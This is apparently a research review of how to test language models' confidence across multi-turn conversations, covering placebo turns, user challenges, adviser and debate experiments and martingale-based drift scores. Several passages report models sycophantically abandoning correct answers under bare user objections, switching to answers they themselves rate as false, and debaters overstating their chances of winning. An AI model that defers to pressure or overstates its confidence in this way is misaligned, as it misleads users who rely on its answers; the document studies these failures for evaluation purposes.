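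P(Sufficient) raises a different problem, because it doesn't measure the probability of being right. Suppose the clues leave four cities, then two, then one, and the model picks at random among those left. It will be right 25%, 50% and 100% of the time. But the clues don't single out a city until the last turn, so a perfect judge of sufficiency would give 0%, 0% and 100%. Its InfoECE would be (25 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 25 points, while confidence that matched the model's accuracy would score 0. P(Sufficient) can therefore score well on InfoECE partly because it misjudges whether the clues are sufficient. A program can still sensibly use P(Sufficient) to decide whether to gather more information, but to decide how far to trust the current answer, it needs a probability that the answer is right.

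### Placebo turns

To separate the effect of the clues from the effect of additional turns, Zhang and colleagues took confidence readings before and after turn i, once with the real clue and once with an uninformative placebo exchange in its place. They wrote 30 placebos for GUESS, such as asking whether the city has roads, and 26 for 20Q, such as asking whether the thing can be put into words. They made 40 comparisons across four models, five readings and two games. Average confidence changed significantly in 27 of them after a real clue and in 18 after a placebo.

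The table shows the published changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The placebo columns use absolute values because any change there is an error.

| Reading | GUESS, placebo | GUESS, real clue | 20Q, placebo | 20Q, real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 2.1 | +2.4 | 3.6 | +2.6 |
| Stated after reasoning | 2.2 | +5.7 | 1.8 | +3.4 |
| Sampling agreement | 2.2 | +9.8 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
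| P(True) | 7.5 | +14.1 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| P(Sufficient) | 11.5 | +3.6 | 3.9 | +12.5 |

P(True) can rise without new evidence, which is the failure the test was designed to find. With Llama 3.1 8B on GUESS, it rose from 73.6% to 85.4% after a placebo, but only to 83.3% after a real clue.

P(Sufficient) usually moved the other way. With Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS, it fell from 14.3% to 3.0% after a placebo and rose to 27.6% after a real clue. Zhang and colleagues count the fall in its favour, as a sign that the reading penalises turns that add nothing. This seems wrong, because hearing that the city has roads doesn't change whether the earlier clues single it out. The reading should stay the same after a placebo, and by that standard P(Sufficient) was the worst of the five readings on GUESS. It may reflect how useful the latest message was rather than all the clues together. If so, it would drop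 whenever the user made small talk in an ordinary conversation.

Qwen2.5-72B fits this suspicion. Its P(Sufficient) on GUESS fell from 65.0% to 53.2% after a placebo and to 52.0% after a real clue, though the second fall was not statistically significant.

Two details of the set-up could explain some of the change in confidence. The model guesses again after the placebo, so the two confidence readings may be for different cities. Asking about the same city both times would prevent this. A few placebos also give a little information. For example, learning that a thing interacts with its environment rules out some abstract answers.

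Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a question and then received four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Claude's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points between the first and fifth turns, mostly because it dropped from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither change was significant. On factual and technical questions, all three models' confidence stayed between about 98% and 100%.

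This is weak evidence of stability, since confidence readings already at or near the limit of the scale have little room to move, and each model answered only 15 questions. A request to elaborate is also not quite a placebo, because the model may notice a problem while explaining its answer. The study's calibration figures are best ignored, partly because a third of the questions had no single correct answer. Also, when Harshavardhan asked Gemini the same questions repeatedly in fresh chats, its calibration error appeared to fall from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second repetition. Nothing carries over between fresh chats, so the improvement probably comes from the scoring.

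### The same clues in one prompt

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model a short summary of the clues in place of the dialogue. Accuracy hardly changed. On 20Q it went from 25.0% to 27.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.9% to 32.3% for the 70B model. Since the summary holds the same facts, confidence should have stayed about the same too, but several readings moved a long way:

- P(Sufficient) on 20Q fell from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 35% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B.
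- P(True) on GUESS fell from 81% to 52% for Llama 3.1 8B.
- Stated confidence on GUESS fell from 87% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 81% to 88% for the 70B model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that summaries improve the calibration of P(Sufficient) in large models and harm it in small ones. But the labels for the two Llama models appear to be swapped in the figures behind this conclusion, since the models' InfoECE for the dialogues is close to the main results only if the labels are exchanged. With the labels exchanged, the summary improved the 8B model's InfoECE on 20Q from 40.3 to 9.8 and worsened the 70B model's from 7.0 to 24.6. Model size then no longer explains the results. A simpler explanation is that P(Sufficient) drops when the clues come as a summary, which improves calibration if it was too high before and harms calibration if it was about right.

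A model's calibration on single prompts therefore may not hold when the same facts arrive over several turns. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of spreading the facts over turns from the effect of rewording them. Pasting the original questions and answers word for word into one message would isolate the effect of the turns.

### Scoring the size of each change

A model can get a perfect Kendall's tau if its confidence rises from 50% to 51% to 52% while its accuracy rises from 10% to 90%. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, require confidence to change by as much as the chance of success does. They also drop the single fixed order of clues that Zhang and colleagues used. For each problem, they prepare several versions with different parts of the evidence and sample ten answers to each version to estimate how often the model succeeds. Before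 the model answers, they ask it to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and they use the probability of "answer now" as its confidence.

Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on one version of a problem and 90% on another. If its confidence is 50% on both, that confidence is right on average but misses the 80-percentage-point change. Li, Shung and Stadie prove that the mean squared error splits into two parts, one for error in the average over a problem's versions and one for error in the changes between them. Here the first part is 0 and the second is 0.16.

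One of their cases is a newborn with a blocked bowel, whose diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease. The figures are for Qwen3.5-9B without special training.

| Evidence shown | Success | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% |
| History, X-ray | 40% | 99% |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 100% | 100% |
| History, X-ray, biopsy, physical examination | 100% | 100% |

Success rose by 80 points and confidence by 4, but both columns have a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so this difference would not show up in that score.

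The untrained reading also depended more on the amount of evidence than on its content. On three-step questions from MuSiQue, it averaged 71% when the prompt contained the paragraphs for only the first two steps. The model answered just 6% of those questions correctly because it also needed the paragraph for the last step.

Newer models had the same weakness. Li, Shung and Stadie added evidence to problems and measured the correlation between changes in a model's confidence and changes in its success rate. On MuSiQue, the correlation was 0.27 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.43 for Kimi K2.6. Asking the models to state a probability gave 0.35 and 0.41. Fine-tuning them to predict their own success rates raised the correlations to 0.72 and 0.63, but on two sets of medical cases the fine-tuned models reached only 0.45 to 0.49. These experiments used separate prompts, so they test how confidence depends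 on evidence but don't measure any effect of the conversation itself.

Where the evidence comes from a known random process, a tester can compute the correct probability at every turn. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed models a series of coin flips, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

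(1 + h) / (2 + t)

If all possible biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next flip after six heads in eight flips is 7/10. A model that gives 55% has reacted too little to the flips, and one that gives 95% has reacted too much. Among seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The small models also gave noticeably different probabilities when all the flips came in one prompt than when they came turn by turn, and this difference shrank as model size increased.

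The overreaction may come partly from how Samanta and colleagues asked the question. They asked for a prediction and measured the probability the model gave each of the two answers. If a coin has come up heads 70% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time. A model that always chose the better option would therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it had judged the coin correctly. Asking the model to state the chance of heads would show whether it had misjudged the evidence.

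### Diagnosis one observation at a time

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer sequences. They turned each of 1,050 published case reports into a series of about 26 observations, with ten possible diagnoses per case. After every observation, the model either waited or submitted a diagnosis, which ended the case. The benchmark includes only cases where three commercial models agreed on the turn at which the evidence first rules out all but one diagnosis. The researchers read the tested model's probabilities for the ten diagnoses in a throwaway copy of the conversation.

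Nine models took part, including Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6. Models that had not yet submitted a diagnosis by the marked turn gave the correct one an average probability of 70% to 86%. Confidence at submission was much less reliable. Qwen3.8-27B submitted before the marked turn in 36.6% of cases and was right in 72.9% of the cases it answered, with an ECE of 31 points. With reasoning mode on, it submitted early in 94.1% of cases, its accuracy fell to 36.8% and its ECE rose to 74 points. ECE was higher with reasoning on in all seven models that Feng and colleagues tested with and without it.

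They also changed the order of the observations before the marked turn. The outcome changed in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. But when a model was still waiting at the marked turn under both orders, its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly the same. Order seems to have affected the decision to submit more than the confidence behind it, though confidence could be compared only in cases where the model waited under both orders.

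In one version of the placebo test, Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeated observation or irrelevant text. Neither adds diagnostic information, yet the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

The results for reasoning mode combine the effect of submitting earlier with any effect of reasoning on how reliable the model's confidence is. A model that submits earlier has seen less evidence, so its accuracy would fall even if it judged each observation equally well. To separate the two effects, a tester should measure confidence at the same turns with reasoning on and off, and keep revealing observations after the model would have submitted.

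## Testing confidence when the user or an opponent disagrees

How much an objection such as "I think that's wrong" should count depends on who makes it. A test of how a model handles disagreement must therefore isolate the effect of the objection and include a standard for how large that effect should be.

### Running the challenge test

The tester takes one answer and responds to it in several ways, each in its own copy of the conversation:

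1. Ask the question and save the history after the model's reply. Read the model's confidence in its answer in a discarded copy.
2. From the saved history, start one branch for each message: a neutral request to answer again, a bare challenge ("I think that's wrong"), a challenge with an argument, and an agreeing message.
3. Let the model reply in each branch and record whether its answer changed.
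4. In discarded copies of each branch, read the model's confidence in its original answer. If it now gives a different answer, read its confidence in that one too.
5. Subtract the change in the neutral branch from the change in each of the others.

A challenge that suggests a different answer should be tested in a separate branch. Tran separated what the user does (asks again, agrees or objects) from any answer the user suggests. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, 119 of which it first answered correctly.

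| User's second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Agrees | 8 | 2 | −0.10 |
| Objects, names no answer | 71 | 12 | −0.16 |
| Names a wrong answer, does not object | 77 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Names the right answer, does not object | 10 | 57 | −0.08 |

Confidence fell by 0.16 after a bare challenge, but it fell by 0.10 when the user merely asked again (first row), so the objection accounts for only about 0.06 of the drop. Confidence also fell by 0.10 when the user agreed, which makes sense only as an effect of the additional turn.

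The table also shows that a bare challenge mostly made the model abandon right answers. The model corrected wrong answers when the user supplied the right one, with or without an objection. Tran also tried 27 everyday rewordings of the messages. On average, 2.6% of all answers went from wrong to right when the user named no answer, compared with 27.5% when the user named the right one.

The fourth step separates a change of answer from a change in confidence in the same answer. In the Baikal exchange, the model went from 80% confidence in one answer to 70% confidence in the opposite answer, so its confidence in the first answer fell from 80% to 30%. A test that counted only changed answers would miss the effect on a model that kept its answer but lowered its confidence from 80% to 65%.

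A model can also switch to an answer that it still rates as false. When the user objected and named a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 30 cases. Tran measured P(True) on the model's current answer, and in those cases it fell by 0.85 on average. The model therefore gave its new answers, on average, no more than about a 16% chance of being true, so the switches look more like deference to the user than persuasion.

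### How far an objection should move the model

If the tester specifies how reliable the objector is, Bayes' rule gives the right shift. Take a question with two possible answers. The model gives its own answer a probability p, and a source that is right with probability r picks the other answer:

new p = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

The same formula applies to a bare "that's wrong" if r is the chance that the user judges an answer correctly, and this chance is the same for right and wrong answers.

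| Source's accuracy | 80% confidence, source disagrees | 80% confidence, source agrees | 95% confidence, source disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 60% | 73% | 86% | 93% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% | 89% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% | 83% |
| 90% | 31% | 97% | 68% |

The model should change its answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. A source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers should not affect the model's answer or its confidence.

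The formula assumes that the source and the model make mistakes independently. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the source 70%. Both would be right on 56% of questions if their errors were independent, but might both be right on 65% if they share training data. In that case, only the model is right on 15% of questions and only the source on 5%, so when they disagree, the model should keep 75% confidence instead of the 63% it should keep if errors were independent.

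Most challenge tests don't specify how reliable the user is, so a model that gives way may be defensible. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that experiments in which assistants abandon answers after a challenge do not show that every changed answer is irrational, because they do not independently establish everything the model believed, what it took the challenge to be evidence of, or how its reports relate to its beliefs.

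A model that has learned how often users object to right and wrong answers might be justified in reacting strongly to objections and hardly at all to agreement. Suppose users object to 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and accept the rest. An objection is then four times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it should lower 80% confidence to 50%. Acceptance is only about 1.2 times as likely when the answer is right, so it should raise 80% confidence to just 83%.

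The defence does not justify a large shift in confidence when the prompt makes the objection uninformative. A tester can set up this case by saying in the conversation that the user's next message is sent automatically after every answer, right or wrong. The model's confidence should then match its confidence in the neutral branch. Alternatively, the tester can state how accurate the objector is and compare the model's shift with the one the formula gives.

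The test should also include cases where the user gives good evidence against the model's answer, because a model that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer.

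Averaged over four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers under unsupported pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the reference note. Qwen3-8B was much better at distinguishing the pressure from the note, with rates of 17.1% and 53.7%. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset cut unsupported changes by 32.9 points, but it also cut corrections after a reference note by 53.7 points. Ma and colleagues recorded only answers. Also recording confidence could show whether a model that kept its answer had taken the note into account.

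### Hiding or showing the model's first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison with Bayes' rule. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model answered with one letter, and they measured its confidence from the token probabilities, using an adjustment fitted on separate questions to make confidence match accuracy.

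A second prompt then offered advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set everything about it. They varied three things:

- **The first answer:** the prompt either showed the model's own first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- **The advice:** the adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer replaced with "xx".
- **The adviser's accuracy:** the prompt gave a figure from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten.

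This makes 36 combinations, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. Replacing its first answer with "xx" gives a baseline that would be impossible with people, because they would remember their answer. When both answers were hidden, Gemma's final confidence was almost exactly what it should have been.

Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 points on average. It also reduced how often Gemma changed its answer, from 32.5% to 13.1%. When no advice was shown, the prompt added no new information about the city. It also contained no earlier reasoning, because the model had given only a letter at the first turn.

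Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the boost came from the model simply copying its earlier answer. They gave it an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and sometimes displayed the wrong choice as its own. The model changed that choice 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its actual answer, so it was still using the question. The boost also remained when the questions were about made-up cities and the prompt listed all their latitudes, which rules out weak recall from training as the explanation.

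But the boost disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The boost seems to depend on the answer being the model's own.

Gemma made the opposite error when the adviser disagreed. When it couldn't see its own answer, its confidence in that answer moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted. When the adviser agreed, its confidence moved 1.10 times as far as warranted, which is close to ideal. In the earlier example of 80% confidence and a 70% accurate source, a shift 2.58 times as large as warranted would lower the model's confidence to 37% instead of 63%, and it would change its answer.

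The ratio of the actual shift in confidence to the correct shift can be misleadingly large when the correct shift is small. If a model is 99% confident and a source that is 60% accurate disagrees, the model's confidence should fall by about half a percentage point. A fall of five points would therefore count as a tenfold overreaction. If the source is 50% accurate, the correct shift is zero and the ratio is undefined.

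Part of the asymmetry may also come from the probability scale. Suppose a model with 80% confidence treats advisers who are 70% accurate as 90% accurate. After disagreement, its confidence falls 2.9 times as far as it should, but after agreement it rises only 1.7 times as far, because little room remains below 100%. Measuring both shifts in log-odds would remove this effect.

Even so, Gemma's overreaction is hard to dispute. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma should have switched only if its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. Instead, with a 50% accurate adviser, it switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 77%, even though the prompt had said that 50% was chance level. That threshold rose to 92% for a 60% accurate adviser and 96% for a 70% accurate one.

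The next table shows how many percentage points final confidence in the first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure. It includes two other models whose token probabilities Kumaran and colleagues could read.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| Hidden | Shown | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +5 | +3 | −2 |
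| Agrees | Shown | +9 | +7 | +5 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30 | −34 | −31 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +9 | +1 | −25 |

In an ordinary chat, the model's first answer stays in its context, so the last row is the relevant one. Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfect in that row only because two large errors cancelled. A tester who ran only that condition would have missed both errors, and they could stop cancelling if the first answer dropped out of the context, for instance after a program shortened the history. The errors did not cancel in GPT-4o, which changed its answer after 83.8% of disagreements even with its first answer in context, compared with 39.2% for Gemma 3 12B.

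OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave no access to token probabilities, but it also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible to it (18.1% of cases) than when it was hidden (42.6%). All these results come from multiple-choice questions and older models.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) closely replicates, on other open models, the boost in confidence from a model seeing its own answer. The researchers showed Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a question with an answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer by 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 when the model chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The difference varied widely between models. With stated percentages, it was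 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all four options for each question, so most of the answers were wrong and many were not what the model would have chosen. Even so, placing an answer in the model's turn rather than the user's raised the model's confidence in it. Every answer had a visible source, so the results cannot separate the model's trust in its own answers from its distrust of the user's. Calibration was better when the answer appeared in the user's message, which suggests that trust in its own answers plays a part. A challenge test must therefore keep the answer in the same place for every confidence reading, or the tester may mistake the effect of moving the answer for a response to the challenge.

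### Two debaters who both expect to win

Debates between models provide another way to test confidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models argue about policy questions in three-round debates. In each round, both debaters privately stated their chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups, which gave 120 observations per set-up.

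When different models debated, average confidence rose from 72.9% in the first round to 83.3% in the last. When each model debated a copy of itself, confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told the copies that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%. Confidence also rose when the copies could see each other's bets.

Only one debater can win, so the two debaters' confidences in winning are probabilities for a claim and its negation, which should add up to 100% if they are consistent. At the end of the debates between different models, they added up to 167% on average. Together, the two models were overconfident in much the same way as a single model that fails the complement test by giving both a claim and its negation a high probability.

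The comparison with a single model is not exact, because the debaters had separate contexts and opposite instructions. Each debater also placed its bet before reading the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's.

That could justify two high numbers in a particular debate, but not the averages. Each debate has one winner, so debaters win half the time overall, and well-calibrated confidence must average 50%. An average of 83.3% is therefore at least 33 points too high, whoever the judges would have picked. The rise in confidence is a separate failure, because speeches that gave one debater good reason to be more confident should have made the other less confident.

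Prasad and Nguyen's results do not isolate the cause of the escalation. Each round adds another speech that the model wrote for its own side, so the own-answer boost could be raising its confidence. The instruction to argue for one side might also affect the stated confidence directly. To separate these, a tester could give the full transcript to a copy of the model that has no side and ask who is winning. If its probabilities for the two sides add up to 100%, the debaters' combined excess over 100% comes from the debating role. Some changes to the prompt reduced the escalation, so it is not a fixed property of the models.

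*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) paired two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first. If the second disagreed, they exchanged criticisms for up to four rounds, and either could change its answer. A model that switched to its opponent's answer often became more confident in it than it had been in its own, while a model that defended its answer did not lose confidence.

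If criticism persuades a model to switch from "no" with 90% confidence to "yes" with 95%, its probability of "yes" rises from 10% to 95%. To justify this change under Bayes' rule, the criticism would have to be 171 times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no".

An argument can be that strong when it exposes a mistake in a calculation, and the models could calculate the answers to these questions. The debates raised accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen, so the higher confidence may be partly justified. But before the debates, the models were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so a rise in confidence is weak evidence that an answer improved. The instructions had also told the first speaker to be confident.

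The defenders' steady confidence is easier to justify. If a convincing criticism would have lowered a model's confidence, a weak one should leave it unchanged or raise it slightly. It is more worrying that both models gave way more often to a confident opponent. If confidence persuades, and debaters overstate it, the more overconfident model can win arguments it should lose. Vamosi could not tell whether the models responded to the opponent's stated confidence itself or to better arguments that came with it.

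### Whether confidence predicts who gives way

If a confidence reading reflects what a model believes, the model should keep its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones when challenged. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested this on seven models. They asked a question, told the model its answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept the answer. Separately, they measured confidence in the first answer with P(True) and, for the open models, with agreement among 100 further samples. The questions covered code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

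To compute the score, they sorted a model's answers into ten groups by confidence and found the share the model kept in each group. The score is the rank correlation between the groups' confidence and those shares. It is +1 if the share rises with each higher-confidence group and −1 if it falls with each one. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Model | Score with P(True) | Score with sampling agreement |
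|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Average scores hide large differences between subjects. With P(True), Llama scored 0.99 on mathematics but −0.89 on factual questions, where it was more likely to defend the answers it rated as doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17 on the science questions.

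The score depends only on the order of the groups, so it shows little about how much confidence affects whether a model keeps its answer. A model that kept 50% of its least confident answers, 51% in the next group and so on up to 59% would score +1, even though it gave up 41% of its most confident answers. Pal and colleagues chose a rank correlation because there is no agreed rate at which a model should keep an answer it holds with, say, 70% confidence. That is true when the challenger's reliability is unknown, but a tester can still report the share of answers kept in each group. The study also doesn't describe a neutral control turn, so some answers may have changed simply because the question was asked again.

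The same study included two other tests of behaviour. In one, the models could bet on 366 forecasting questions at stated market odds. No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, although GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin. The market odds are evidence, but taking them into account does not justify these reversals. A model that believed 70% and saw a market price of 45% might reasonably move to 55%, which would still favour the same side. In the other test, the models could use a search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer. They generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure.

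Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. Across the three tests, the correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged 0.17, ranging from −0.46 for one version of the betting test to 0.69 for one version of the search test. In the challenge test, the correlation was 0.16 when confidence was measured with P(True) and 0.45 when it was measured with sampling agreement. Consistency correlated more strongly with task accuracy, averaging 0.51.

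These correlations compare at most seven models, and with seven, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The average of 0.17 therefore does not establish that calibration and consistent behaviour are unrelated, but it does mean that a good calibration score cannot replace a challenge test.

Within one model and task, confidence can predict behaviour much better. In the latitude experiment, the more confident Gemma 3 12B was at first, the less often it changed its answer, even in the baseline where it saw neither its own answer nor any advice. Stated confidence might also predict behaviour better than the confidence measures Pal and colleagues used in their challenge test. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, while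 token probabilities are more closely related to whether the answer is right. If so, the best measure for predicting when a model will change its answer under challenge may not be the best for deciding whether to trust that answer.

Asking a model for its confidence can also change the behaviour being tested. When Pal and colleagues had the open models end their first reply with a confidence percentage, the consistency score based on sampling agreement rose by 0.19, while the one based on P(True) rose by only 0.01. If a product displays confidence, testers should leave that feature on when challenging the model.

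## Telling sound updating from drift over a whole conversation

Over ten turns, a model's confidence in a claim might rise from 60% to 75% because of new evidence or because of drift. If nobody knows how much each message should change the model's confidence, a tester can't check each turn separately. But the tester can look for patterns across many conversations, because a model that updates soundly cannot predict the direction of its next update.

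### Which rises in confidence are sound

Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 0.6. At the next turn a clue may appear, with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.3 if A is false. The model should therefore expect the clue with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Bayes' rule gives its new probability in each case:

P(A given the clue) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8

P(A given no clue) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3

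The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the probability the model started with. This equality is the martingale property. If the weighted average were 0.7, the model should have started at 0.7.

The property holds for a fixed claim, but not for whichever answer is currently best. If the clue doesn't appear, the best answer becomes not-A, with a confidence of 0.7.

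| What the tester tracks | Before | Clue appears | No clue | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in the current best answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Average confidence in the correct answer | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

A sound model's confidence in its best answer should therefore rise on average, so a high Kendall's tau for its current guess is not a sign of a fault. Confidence in the correct answer also rises on average, so a tester who picks claims because they are true will see a rise even in a perfect model. One suitable fixed claim is the model's first answer, which the tester can track throughout the conversation even if the model later changes its answer. If confidence in first answers rises on average over many questions, something is probably wrong.

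Apparent drift could come from the model's expectations about the evidence, since the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are its own estimates of how likely the clue is to appear or not. If the clue in fact appeared in 90% of conversations, the average final confidence would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The model would seem to drift upwards even though it followed Bayes' rule on its own assumptions every time.

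### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that needs no answer key. They fit a straight line to many belief changes:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The score is the slope M, which should be zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise more than low ones. He and colleagues call this entrenchment. With M = 0.10, a claim at 0.8 gains 5 percentage points more per step than a claim at 0.3. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall back and low ones to recover, as they would if the model had overreacted earlier.

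The experiments tracked belief during a model's own reasoning, not across user turns. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The tasks were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and predicting whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, and GPT-4o, as judge, filled in a probability after each step of the text. Each model was tested under three system prompts, so there are 18 scores per task for each way of reasoning. The averages below come from the published scores.

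| Task | Step by step: average M | Significantly positive | Debate: average M | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 15 of 18 | −0.01 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 11 of 18 |

Step-by-step reasoning entrenched beliefs in almost every case. He and colleagues give 0.086 for paper acceptance, which matches their scores only if one drops the minus signs. They conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but for paper acceptance their scores suggest the opposite. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference overall. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group trained to reason at length, was the least entrenched.

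On forecasting questions, set-ups with larger scores also had worse Brier scores. Forecasts from set-ups scoring about 0.04 were worse than always saying 50%. This is a correlation across set-ups, and a bad prompt could cause both problems. For example, one of the three prompts told the model to argue only for what it already believed. He et al. did not find the same link for paper acceptance.

The score may reflect the judge's belief rather than the model's, because the judge was instructed to give its own probability as an independent observer after reading each step. If a model has reached its final confidence by the first sentence and then lists its reasons, a judge that is slow to notice will raise its probability step by step, producing a positive slope even though the model's confidence never changed. Other judges' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.75, and two human raters'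 at 0.88 and 0.72, but they could all be slow in the same way. In a conversation, a tester can avoid the problem by measuring the model's own confidence in discarded copies of the conversation.

A slope of zero does not by itself show that a model updates soundly. A model that added 5 points to every claim at every turn would have M = 0, because the constant would account for all of the drift. A model that entrenched on half its questions and overreacted on the other half could also have M = 0. Testers should report both the constant and the slope, broken down by type of question.

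### How noise imitates overreaction

Noisy readings push the slope below zero even if the model updates perfectly. Suppose a reading comes out too high by chance. The prior belief is then too high, and the change to the next reading is too low by the same amount, so high priors seem to go with falls. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive the slope that a rational agent would show:

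M = −σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. If the standard deviation is 20 points for true beliefs and 10 for the noise, the slope is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2. With that much noise, a model with a true slope of +0.1 would have a measured slope of −0.12, so the tester would diagnose overreaction in a model that was entrenching.

This kind of noise cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. Their judge also filled in all the steps of a text at once, so its errors probably carried over from step to step, which makes the bias smaller.

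Akke and colleagues correct the slope by bringing in the reading from one turn earlier, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the change:

corrected M = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

where Cov is the covariance and bₜ is the reading at turn t. They checked this on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, with noise added to its readings. The ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero. The correction assumes that the noise at one turn is independent of the noise at the next. It also needs three turns. For a two-turn test, a tester could take two readings of the first turn in separate copies, use one as the prior belief and subtract the other to get the change.

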